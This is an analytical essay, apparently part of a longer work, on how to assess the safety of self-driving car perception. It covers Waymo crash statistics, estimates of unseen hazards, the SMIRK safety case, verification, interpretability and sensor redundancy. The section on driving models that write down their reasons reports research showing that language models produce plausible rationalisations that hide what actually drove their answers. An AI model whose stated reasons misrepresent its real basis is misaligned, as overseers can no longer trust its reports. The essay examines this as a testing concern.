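
The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals use a Poisson distribution for Waymo's crashes and treat the human crash rate as exact, which is reasonable because human drivers have covered billions of miles. The intervals account for chance but not for errors in the comparison.

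Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, regardless of fault, unless the car was parked in a proper space. A crash counts as serious if anyone inside or outside the Waymo car was seriously hurt. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions and 93 per cent fewer with pedestrians, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Since crash rates vary within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the total mileage of all vehicles would make human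 drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Human drivers do not report every crash to the police. For the comparison of all injuries, Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the main finding does not depend on it. Waymo does not correct the other two comparisons for underreporting, which probably favours the human drivers. It has also not adjusted for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

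Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published the method in a peer-reviewed journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the fleet had reached 56.7 million miles. Waymo did the original studies itself, but it also releases the data behind its figures, so outside researchers can repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made an independent check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Automated vehicle companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers first judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28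 per million miles, which is 68 per cent below the human rate of 4.06. Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers, close to Waymo's own result.

The reduction varied between cities, from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the fleet had driven little, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. Selecting the crashes involved judgement, and the mileage came from Waymo, which discloses it voluntarily. Its competitors don't disclose theirs, so the institute could not calculate their crash rates.

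Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports further limits of the study. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, and lower speeds tend to make crashes milder. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, but that share alone cannot show whether the cars' perception is weaker in the dark or they drive more at night.

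The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The average is the right comparison for estimating how a fleet changes the number of injuries on today's roads. It is less useful for deciding whether a car failed to see something that any competent driver would have seen.

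### Deaths, updates and new places

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a news report on Tucson.com, found one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, then another car hit him and drove away. If the formula counts every fatal crash regardless of fault, as Waymo does for its other outcomes, a test that allows one death needs 435 million miles.

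Waymo also offers a simulation as evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. People caused all of these crashes, so we can learn little from them about deaths that might result from an error only a neural network would make.

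The crash record also combines every software version that has driven without a human on board. Waymo explains that dividing the miles into smaller groups would leave too little data for firm conclusions. A large fleet can partly overcome this. Quartz (2026) puts the total at over 220 million miles in March, so the cars were covering almost 4 million miles a week by the summer. Human drivers in these areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. About 14 million miles without such a crash would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a new version is no worse than human drivers, and the fleet would cover that distance in four weeks. Showing the same for deaths, at RAND's rate, would take more than a year. In either case, passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the new version before the evidence arrives.

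Waymo describes the figures as retrospective validation and does not claim that they can replace approval before release. It decides whether a version is ready using a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence.

Results from one city are weak evidence about another. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in 8.6 million miles, which its website shows as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had 1.9 such crashes on average over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the results don't measure how well the sensors and detector work in it.

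The comparison also leaves out freeways. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, according to Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in a Bulgarian newspaper. Three of the cars had entered an active construction zone on 5 November, and another had tried to get round police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic the next day. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) cites the company's recall filing, which lists eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury.

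A crash rate would have included none of these eleven incidents even if it had covered freeways, just as it leaves out the times Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone. Road driving exposed the problem, but similar incidents occurred in the autumn, after Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May to improve how the cars handle construction sites. A developer can learn from more miles that a failure exists, and later whether a repair worked, but not how to make the repair.

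### Estimating what nobody has seen

Every kilometre also adds to a list of things the car has encountered. Statisticians can estimate from such a list how much is missing from it. I. J. Good published the method, known as Good–Turing estimation, in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 encounters into kinds, and 50 of these kinds occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is 50 divided by 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. This is because, if any one encounter is removed from the list, the other 9,999 still include its kind unless that kind occurred only once. That exception applies to 50 of the 10,000 encounters, so one encounter in 200 is new compared with the rest.

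The estimate is that 0.5 per cent of encounters will be of unseen kinds, and most new things are harmless. If the car has one encounter per kilometre, that is 5,000 new encounters in a million kilometres. To stay below one hazardous event per million kilometres, the car must mishandle fewer than one in 5,000 of these, even if it makes no mistakes with anything familiar. The developer cannot learn from Good–Turing estimation whether the car will meet that standard.

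*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to situations a developer has seen too rarely to rely on. It estimates the blind-spot mass, which is the share of future cases that will belong to kinds with fewer than a chosen number of examples, such as five. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on well-represented and poorly represented cases, weighted by their shares.

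In an invented example, 5 per cent of pedestrians belong to poorly represented kinds. A detector misses one in 100 of them and one in 10,000 of the others. Overall it misses only about six in 10,000 pedestrians, but the poorly represented 5 per cent account for 84 per cent of the misses. A developer who knows this can collect more images of those kinds instead of more ordinary traffic.

Pal and colleagues tested the idea on movement sensors and hospital records, not on driving. One set of sensor data contained 1,533 five-second recordings of people doing 14 activities. Separating these activities by sensor tilt produced 44 categories, and adding intensity of movement produced 78. The blind-spot mass rose at each step. With still finer distinctions, it reached about 95 per cent for a minimum of five examples per category. They found a similar share for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions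 and see this as evidence that the problem is general.

In the experiments, the estimate also depended heavily on how finely the kinds were defined. As the kinds became finer, the share that looked familiar fell from almost everything to almost nothing. Pal and colleagues note that merging kinds can only lower the estimate, so a coarse list gives a minimum for the true blind spot.

Good–Turing estimation also assumes that the encounters are independent samples from conditions that do not change. Successive camera frames of the same pedestrian are not independent, so engineers would have to count her once. The sensor recordings in the study overlapped by half, so they were not independent either. If the fleet moves to a city with snow, the estimate no longer applies.

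### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that even a developer who finds failures steadily may make little progress by repairing them. A distribution has a heavy tail if very rare kinds of event are so numerous that together they make up a substantial share of the total.

Two hypothetical fleets each meet one dangerous surprise per million kilometres. In the first fleet, the surprises have ten causes, each appearing about once in 10 million km. In the second, they have 100,000 causes, each appearing about once in 100 billion km. Each fleet drives 100 million km and meets about 100 surprises, and its developers fix every cause they find.

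If the developer waits until the end to make repairs, the first fleet will have met each of its ten causes about ten times. The chance of missing a particular cause is less than 1 in 20,000, so the repairs remove nearly all the danger. The second fleet will have met about 100 different causes. Repairing them removes 100 of the 100,000 causes, or 0.1 per cent, and leaves a rate of 0.999 surprises per million kilometres. Even after 100 billion kilometres, a thousand times as far, the second fleet would not have met 37 per cent of its causes.

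The example assumes that all causes within a fleet are equally frequent, that each repair works completely and that no repair creates a new problem. Real causes vary in frequency, so the first repairs usually help more than they do in the second fleet. The other two assumptions are optimistic, as Waymo's experience with construction zones illustrates. A developer may also do better than the example suggests if one repair removes many causes. Adding a radar, for instance, could deal with thousands of reasons a camera might miss a stationary lorry.

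A developer cannot tell from the crash rate which of the two fleets it has, because both start with the same rate. Engineers can use Good–Turing estimation to help distinguish them by applying it to the surprises instead of to all encounters. In the first fleet, each cause has occurred about ten times and probably none has occurred only once, so the method estimates that almost no future surprises will have new causes. In the second, nearly all 100 causes have occurred only once, so it estimates that nearly all future surprises will have new causes.

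This works only if the developer holds back the repairs or replays the recorded drives through the old software. If engineers repaired each cause after its first appearance, every cause would occur only once in both fleets. The developer would then have to watch whether surprises become less frequent. The surprises would stop after ten repairs in the first fleet and continue at almost the same rate in the second.

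Both calculations require engineers to decide which surprises have the same cause. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026, when Waymo's fleet had already driven more than 220 million miles. A car stopped at a junction when a police officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Engineers could classify this as "police officer directing traffic", which the fleet must have met many times, or as "officer hidden after giving a signal", which might have occurred only once.

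In that case they can at least see that the car's behaviour changed when the officer disappeared from view. With a missed pedestrian, they usually cannot tell why the network failed. If they file two misses with different causes under "pedestrian in glare", they will count one cause instead of two, underestimate how many causes remain, and perhaps repair only one.

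## The case for examining the perception network itself

Some researchers want to examine the network itself to find out why it missed a pedestrian. They argue that tests only sample its behaviour, whereas an engineer who knew what the network relies on could say where else it must fail and whether a repair will also work in places nobody has tested.

Much of the work on assuring perception components measures how often a component errs, in which conditions, and how much harm the errors could do. Testers can collect this evidence about performance without looking inside the network. Evidence about mechanism concerns what the network responds to in an image and how that produces the output. Work on performance is much further advanced, and the industry's guidance is based mainly on it.

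### Guidance for building the component

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, developers begin with a safety argument and safety requirements for the AI component. They then manage the data, develop and test the model, and repeat the cycle as they learn more. The requirements come from the vehicle's functions, the range of inputs the component will receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

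Pavlitska and colleagues list the model properties that the document covers, including robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability and bias. Engineers can assess most of these from the network's outputs. It is less clear whether the document covers explainability, because Pavlitska and colleagues say that it does but leave that box empty in their table comparing standards. ISO says that the document focuses on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. In February 2026, ISO marked it for revision.

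AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a process from the University of York, specifies more precisely what evidence developers should produce. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, writing its safety requirements, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it on data not used in training, and testing it inside the complete system. Each stage ends with an argument that the developers did it adequately. Together the stages call for 34 documents, data sets and other items.

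### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a pedestrian detector

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. They published everything, including the software and 185 gigabytes of images. The simulated car drives at up to 70 km/h on a simple country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a detector called YOLOv5s checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly check, then compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much. The check is meant to prevent braking for objects that are not people.

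The requirements include these limits:

- The component must find at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It must miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres.
- It may produce at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, it may miss the pedestrian at most once.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The team trained the detector on three of them, two men and a woman, and used two others for internal tests. Engineers who had not developed the model then tested it on the last three: a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a child. All the figures walked or ran through the same 616 scenarios, which varied their speed, direction and distance.

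| Group in the final test | Images with a pedestrian | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Male construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Child | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Anyone touching the edge of the picture | 1,031 | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |

Borg and colleagues identify the child as the most troublesome case and show that nearly all failures to detect the child happened more than 80 metres away, outside the range the requirements cover. They conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement.

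Their results support a less favourable reading. The anomaly check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. Since every figure was used in the same scenarios, he appeared within 50 metres in roughly 29,000 images. SMIRK therefore missed him in about 9 per cent of those, above the 7 per cent limit. The component passed because the limit applies to the average over all figures, which was 3.2 per cent. It also had two or more misses in 2.3 per cent of the five-image sequences. The written requirement allows 1 per cent, but the table of results uses a limit of 3 per cent.

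Without the anomaly check, the detector produced twice as many false detections as the requirements allow. The check fixed this but caused the problem with the construction worker. Borg and colleagues already knew the check was unreliable at very short range and switched it off below 10 metres. But the woman was equally new to the network and walked the same routes, and the check added only 13 misses for her, so something about the worker's appearance must matter. The results don't show whether it is the colour of his clothes, their pattern or his outline, so a developer would not know which other pedestrians the check will reject.

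In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 basic scenarios but still hit two, who started 15 and 20 metres ahead of the car. It never braked for a cube, cone, sphere or pyramid. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a real road. The simulated landscape contains only what a programmer puts there, so the detector's only training examples of non-pedestrians were empty scenery and one cylinder. All the simulated people have the same radar signature. The team also notes that SMIRK's networks provide no explanations for their outputs, and warns against using the system in a real vehicle.

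### From missed frames to crashes

A developer cannot tell from a miss rate how often the car will crash. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component, which has not happened for Level 3 systems.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose an argument called ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception) to supply the connection. Engineers list the driving situations in which a particular series of perception errors would cause a crash. For each situation, they calculate

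crash rate ≤ frequency of the situation × probability of enough errors × probability that those errors cause a crash

and add the results, with an allowance for situations they left out.

Their worked example is a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, using a lidar detector that produces ten results a second. The tracking software forgets a vehicle after nine missed frames in a row. Simulation showed that a further five frames without braking could make a crash unavoidable, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the probability of at least 14 misses is

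P = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

Salay and colleagues measured p on recordings from Karlsruhe, Germany. They expected more misses in crowded scenes, so they treated scenes with more than ten objects within 40 metres separately.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
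| Frames in which the detector missed the vehicle ahead | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |

The probability of 14 misses is about 1 in 10,000 per approach, weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs. The team assumes that a car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and crashes whenever there are 14 misses, which gives at most one crash in about 5,000 km.

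That is far too many for a real car, but the figure is an upper limit. Crowded scenes contribute almost 90 per cent of the risk, even though the detector did slightly better in them, because only 67 frames were crowded, too few for a precise estimate. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the limit would fall to about one crash in 44,000 km. A developer can therefore see where to collect more data. After retraining the detector, the developer only has to measure the miss rates again and can keep the rest of the argument.

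The assumption of independence is much more dangerous. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that if the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably go on missing it. Suppose the detector never recognises one stopped vehicle in 1,000. The average miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in this test. But the automated car now hits one stopped vehicle in 1,000, or one every 500 km, which is ten times the calculated limit. To correct the formula, engineers would have to know which vehicles cause persistent misses. They can test the unusual vehicles they think of, but to find the others they would need to know what the network relies on.

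### Readable rules for unreliable conditions

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tried to describe in plain terms when a detector makes errors. They ran a large YOLOv5 detector on 6,127 street photographs and recorded whether it made an error in each. A learning program then grouped the photographs by eight conditions: weather, type of road, time of day, blur, brightness, clearness and two measures of contrast. The program gave each group a typical example and a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect an error".

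Two of the program's ten rules predicted errors. One covers dark city streets on clear nights, and the other city streets under an overcast daytime sky with particular values for brightness, contrast and clearness. Salvi and colleagues excluded both sets of conditions from the ODD, which left 87 per cent of a separate set of test pictures within it. An engineer can read such a rule, check it against photographs and put it in a safety case.

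The detector was not very reliable in the remaining conditions either. Salvi and colleagues used the ISCaP example of the stopped car and got an upper limit of 0.23 for the rate of dangerous misses. Because they count every missed frame as a crash, instead of requiring 14, their calculation would allow a crash about every 2 km. That figure is useless as an estimate of risk, but it shows how much of the original example's safety came from the tracker.

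Salvi and colleagues also used the rules as a runtime monitor, a separate component that judges during the drive whether to trust perception. Dangerous misses occurred in about one test image in 200, and the monitor caught none of them. They claim in the abstract that it increased safety more than other monitors did, but in their tables its safety gain is the smallest, below even random guessing. It raised by far the fewest false alarms. They attribute the small safety gain to having already excluded the worst conditions.

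Like the link that Adee and colleagues found between missed vehicles and dense traffic, these rules describe the street and not the network. A better camera would help if the detector fails on dark streets because the image is grainy, but not if it fails because few training pictures showed people at night.

### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification comes closer to the network's mechanism because it works with the weights. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property of the output, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A typical set contains all images that differ from one photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the property might be that the network still reports a pedestrian.

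An invented example network takes two pixels, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One artificial neuron computes a − b and replaces negative results with zero. Another does the same with b − a. The pedestrian score is 0.3 minus both outputs, and the network reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. Each neuron can reach 0.2, so a quick calculation that subtracts both maximums gives a worst score of −0.1, which is too low to prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. But the two neurons can never be active together. If a verification program considers a ≥ b and a < b separately, it subtracts at most 0.2 in each case. The score therefore never falls below 0.1, which proves that the network reports a pedestrian for every input in this range.

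Every neuron that may or may not be active can double the number of cases to check. With 30 such neurons there are already about a billion cases, so practical verification programs use approximations to skip most of them. Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. By 2022, an annual competition for verification programs included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but its tasks allowed only very small changes to an image. Network size alone is therefore a poor measure of progress, because a tiny change leaves most neurons firmly on or off, but a change as large as a pedestrian taking a step leaves a great many undecided. Borg and colleagues relied on testing for SMIRK's detector, which has about 7.5 million weights, because they considered testing substantially more mature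 for such networks.

The harder problem is stating the right set of images. It is easy to write inequalities that describe every image whose pixels are all within two brightness levels of a given photograph. It is hard to define the set of all images of a pedestrian, because a formula that decided whether an image belongs to that set would be a perfect pedestrian detector. Engineers can describe some useful changes mathematically, such as a brighter picture or a slight rotation, and prove that the detector tolerates them. For a two-megapixel photograph of a woman, the set with two brightness levels contains more images than anyone could ever test, but they all show her in the same place, so the proof does not cover her one step further to the left. If the network misses her in the original photograph, the program might prove that it misses her in all the others too.

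### Maps of what mattered in the image

An attribution map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to an output. One method calculates how much the network's pedestrian score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another covers one patch at a time with grey and records how far the score falls. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the patch hides a man's head and shoulders, the network apparently relies on them. However, the grey square may itself lower the score, because the network never saw one in training.

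These maps are easy to believe because they often highlight what a person would look at. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether they depend on what the network has learned by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until the network could no longer recognise anything. A map that explains the trained network should then change completely. Some methods passed, including the simple one based on pixel brightness. Others, such as guided backpropagation, still produced nearly the same picture because they mostly traced the edges of objects. An engineer who saw a neatly outlined pedestrian in such a map could wrongly conclude that the network had recognised the pedestrian by that outline.

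Even when a method passes, its map shows only where the network responded, but the important question is what it responded to. A bright patch on the man's coat could mean that the network uses the coat's texture or its shape. To find out which, engineers have to change one and keep the other the same.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski et al., 2017) tested which parts of a camera image Nvidia's PilotNet used to steer. PilotNet turned camera images directly into a steering angle, and its saliency maps highlighted lane markings, the edge of the road and other cars. Shifting only the highlighted parts of the image sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest had much less effect. This is good evidence that the network steered by the highlighted features. The experiment confirmed a sensible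 strategy but did not predict a failure that road tests had missed.

### Features inside the network

Researchers can also study the numbers that pass between the network's layers. They can train a probe, a simple program that reads a property such as "wet road" from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the numbers that represent a wet road and see whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder breaks the numbers into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. People then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

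The most convincing example of a predicted failure comes from outside driving. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) examined CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. They found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to writing about it. One responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, which suggested that adding dollar signs to a picture could make CLIP misclassify it as a piggy bank. The team confirmed this by putting dollar signs over a photograph of a dog. CLIP also classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

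An engineer working from a conventional list of test conditions would be unlikely to have tried this, and the discovery applies to a whole class of images. The equivalent for a car would be to find that a feature for orange sky raises the pedestrian score, predict that the detector will miss dark figures against a white shop window, and confirm it on the street. PilotNet's maps and the rules by Salvi and colleagues do much less than this.

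Internal analysis also faces practical obstacles. People name features by looking at examples, so they can overlook part of what a feature responds to. The named features may explain only some of the network's behaviour, and a failure can come from the rest. Retraining may change the features, so engineers would have to recheck the analysis after an update. If they find an alarming feature, they still need a test to show that it causes dangerous behaviour. In practice, internal analysis would therefore mostly supply ideas for the search methods described earlier, including properties that nobody had thought to vary.

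### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some newer driving models contain a language model and produce a planned path along with a sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian between parked vans". If these sentences were accurate, engineers could read the reasons for every decision without analysing any weights.

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim et al., 2018) distinguishes explanations that reflect what the driving network attended to from rationalisations, which merely sound right for the scene. A model can learn to rationalise from human descriptions of driving videos. People watching a car slow behind another might write "because the traffic light is red", and the model can learn to write the same whenever a red light is visible, whether or not the light affected its braking.

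Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes its reasoning before it plans a path. Nvidia reports that additional training improved the consistency between the reasoning and the path by 37 per cent. This is useful because a car that drives on after its written reasoning calls for a stop is plainly faulty. But the text and the path can also agree when the stated reason is wrong. For example, the text might cite a pedestrian when the car slowed only because of the brake lights ahead. Engineers could test this by removing the pedestrian from the images and leaving the brake lights. If the car still slows exactly as before, the pedestrian was not the reason it slowed.

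Experiments of this kind on general language models are discouraging. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even where it was wrong, and justified the choice with plausible arguments that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Those models are now old, and a driving model receives different training. Still, a developer has to test separately whether the model's written reasons are accurate.

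*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in the automotive standards ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the aims people intend. Language models also take time to respond, so the paper works through a safety argument for delayed steering.

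### Nobody understands the driver's brain either

Advocates of search argue that if behaviour is enough evidence to license a person, it should be enough for a machine that has passed millions of tests, even if nobody understands how it works. A driving examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour without knowing how the learner's brain recognises a pedestrian, and the state then lets that person drive almost anywhere for decades. People are also poor at explaining their own mistakes. A driver who hits a cyclist may sincerely say that the cyclist came from nowhere.

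A driving examiner already knows a lot about how people drive, which the comparison leaves out. People have broadly similar eyes and brains, and examiners have more than a century of experience with human drivers. They don't need to test whether a learner who stops for a woman in a coat will also stop for a man in work clothes. SMIRK's anomaly check, however, accepted a new figure in business clothes and rejected thousands of images of a construction worker on the same routes. A short test is informative about a person because examiners can infer what it doesn't cover from how other people behave. Engineers have no comparable record of similar networks to rely on when they test a newly trained one.

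Human drivers also make different errors, so if one has trouble seeing in low sun, others may not. But a company installs the same network in all its cars, so they may all miss a pedestrian in the same light, and an update can introduce that fault to every car overnight.

None of this proves that engineers must understand how the network works. A fleet with a long enough record on unchanged software provides direct evidence of how that software behaves on those roads, and Waymo's low injury rate can be measured without understanding its network. Understanding the mechanism would be most useful where no such record exists, such as after retraining, in a new city or with a rare kind of pedestrian. For now, developers still have to test a network on images of people in unfamiliar clothes to find out whether it will recognise them.

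## The case for limiting what depends on the network

Even if engineers can't test a perception network in every situation it will encounter or work out why it fails, they can design the car so that the network's failures do little harm. The designer of a lift doesn't have to predict when or why a cable will snap, because a device grips the guide rails if the cabin falls. Supporters of this approach assume that the network will eventually miss a pedestrian, and ask what else in the car could prevent the collision.

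### Driving only where the detector works

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 lets developers restrict a function instead of improving it. The simplest restriction is a lower speed. The taxi in the section on ISO 21448 is travelling at 50 km/h when it detects a man in glare at 15 metres, and it hits him. With the same brakes, it could stop in time from any speed up to 41 km/h. To set this limit, the developer has to know how late the detector can be, but not why it is late. If the detector never finds the man, a lower speed only makes his injuries less severe.

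A company can also exclude certain weather, hours or roads, as Waymo did when it paused its freeway service. The car must then detect when an excluded condition begins, often using the same perception system whose weakness made the restriction necessary. If the network misclassifies fog as empty road, the car may miss a pedestrian and fail to detect that it has left its ODD.

Salvi and colleagues left this problem open. They excluded two sets of conditions in which their detector was unreliable, and assumed that a separate monitor would detect when the car leaves the ODD. In their experiment, the dataset's labels supplied the weather, the type of street and the time of day, which a car on the road would have to determine for itself.

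One solution is to use other sensors for this job. In *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020), dedicated ODD sensors feed a checker, which changes the driving mode so that the car does not rely on neural networks in conditions they handle poorly. This approach suits conditions that are easy to measure. A car can calculate the sun's position from a clock and its location, look up the type of road on a map, and measure the temperature. Roadworks are harder because the car usually has to recognise them in images. Developers also cannot exclude conditions that nobody has identified.

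### Adding a different kind of sensor

Suppose a developer mounts an identical second camera beside the first and runs the same network on its images. If one camera's cable breaks, the other still works. But if glare washes out a man in the road, both cameras record almost the same picture, and the network will probably miss him in both.

A camera detector may miss a van with an empty road printed on its back, but lidar pulses and radar waves bounce off the van whatever the picture shows. The developer gets this protection without having to anticipate printed vans, which is an advantage over a scenario library.

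In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, explain why different sensors should make different errors. Radar works in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera works poorly in bad weather but doesn't react to those objects. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects, whereas lidar may report objects that aren't there.

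The developer must decide what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either of two channels reports an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both miss, but it reacts to false alarms from either. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, false alarms become rare but misses become more frequent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use three channels and treat a situation as dangerous if at least two of them do. If each channel independently misses one dangerous situation in 1,000, at least two will miss the same situation about three times in a million.

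Separate channels could also make testing much shorter. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) proposes one channel with only cameras and another with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely by itself. If each goes 10,000 hours between dangerous failures and the failures are independent, Weast calculates that they will fail together once in 100 million hours. He expects a fleet of 100 cars to demonstrate the 10,000 hours in a few months. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, so both proposals come from companies that sell such systems.

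### When both channels miss the same object

These calculations depend heavily on the channels failing independently. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss one object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in a million. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the object, such as wet snow covering both sensors. Out of a million objects, the camera misses 1,000. The radar misses the ten with the shared cause, plus about one of the other 990 by coincidence. Both channels then miss the same object about 11 times in a million instead of once.

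Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels with the same small miss rate p:

joint miss rate ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both channels always miss the same objects. For a miss rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Objects missed by both, per million | Improvement over one channel |
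|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 601 | 1.7 times |

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of networks that classified handwritten letters or small colour photographs. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate sets. Using a different architecture for the second network made almost no difference. Penalising shared errors during training could reduce the correlation for letters to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

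Giving the networks different inputs helped more. When five networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles, the average correlation was about 0.25. This is the experiment most like using different sensors. But the networks misread roughly a quarter of the digits, and the correlation could be quite different for detectors that miss one object in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

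Evidence from real sensors is less direct. *VaLID* (2024) compared detectors on KITTI, a public set of street recordings, and found that some camera detectors recognised objects that a lidar detector missed. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that in nuScenes, another public dataset, camera and lidar detections overlapped most for objects very close to the car. The second sensor may therefore help least at long range, where a fast car needs the most warning. But this overlap does not give the number of objects that both sensors miss, which the formula requires.

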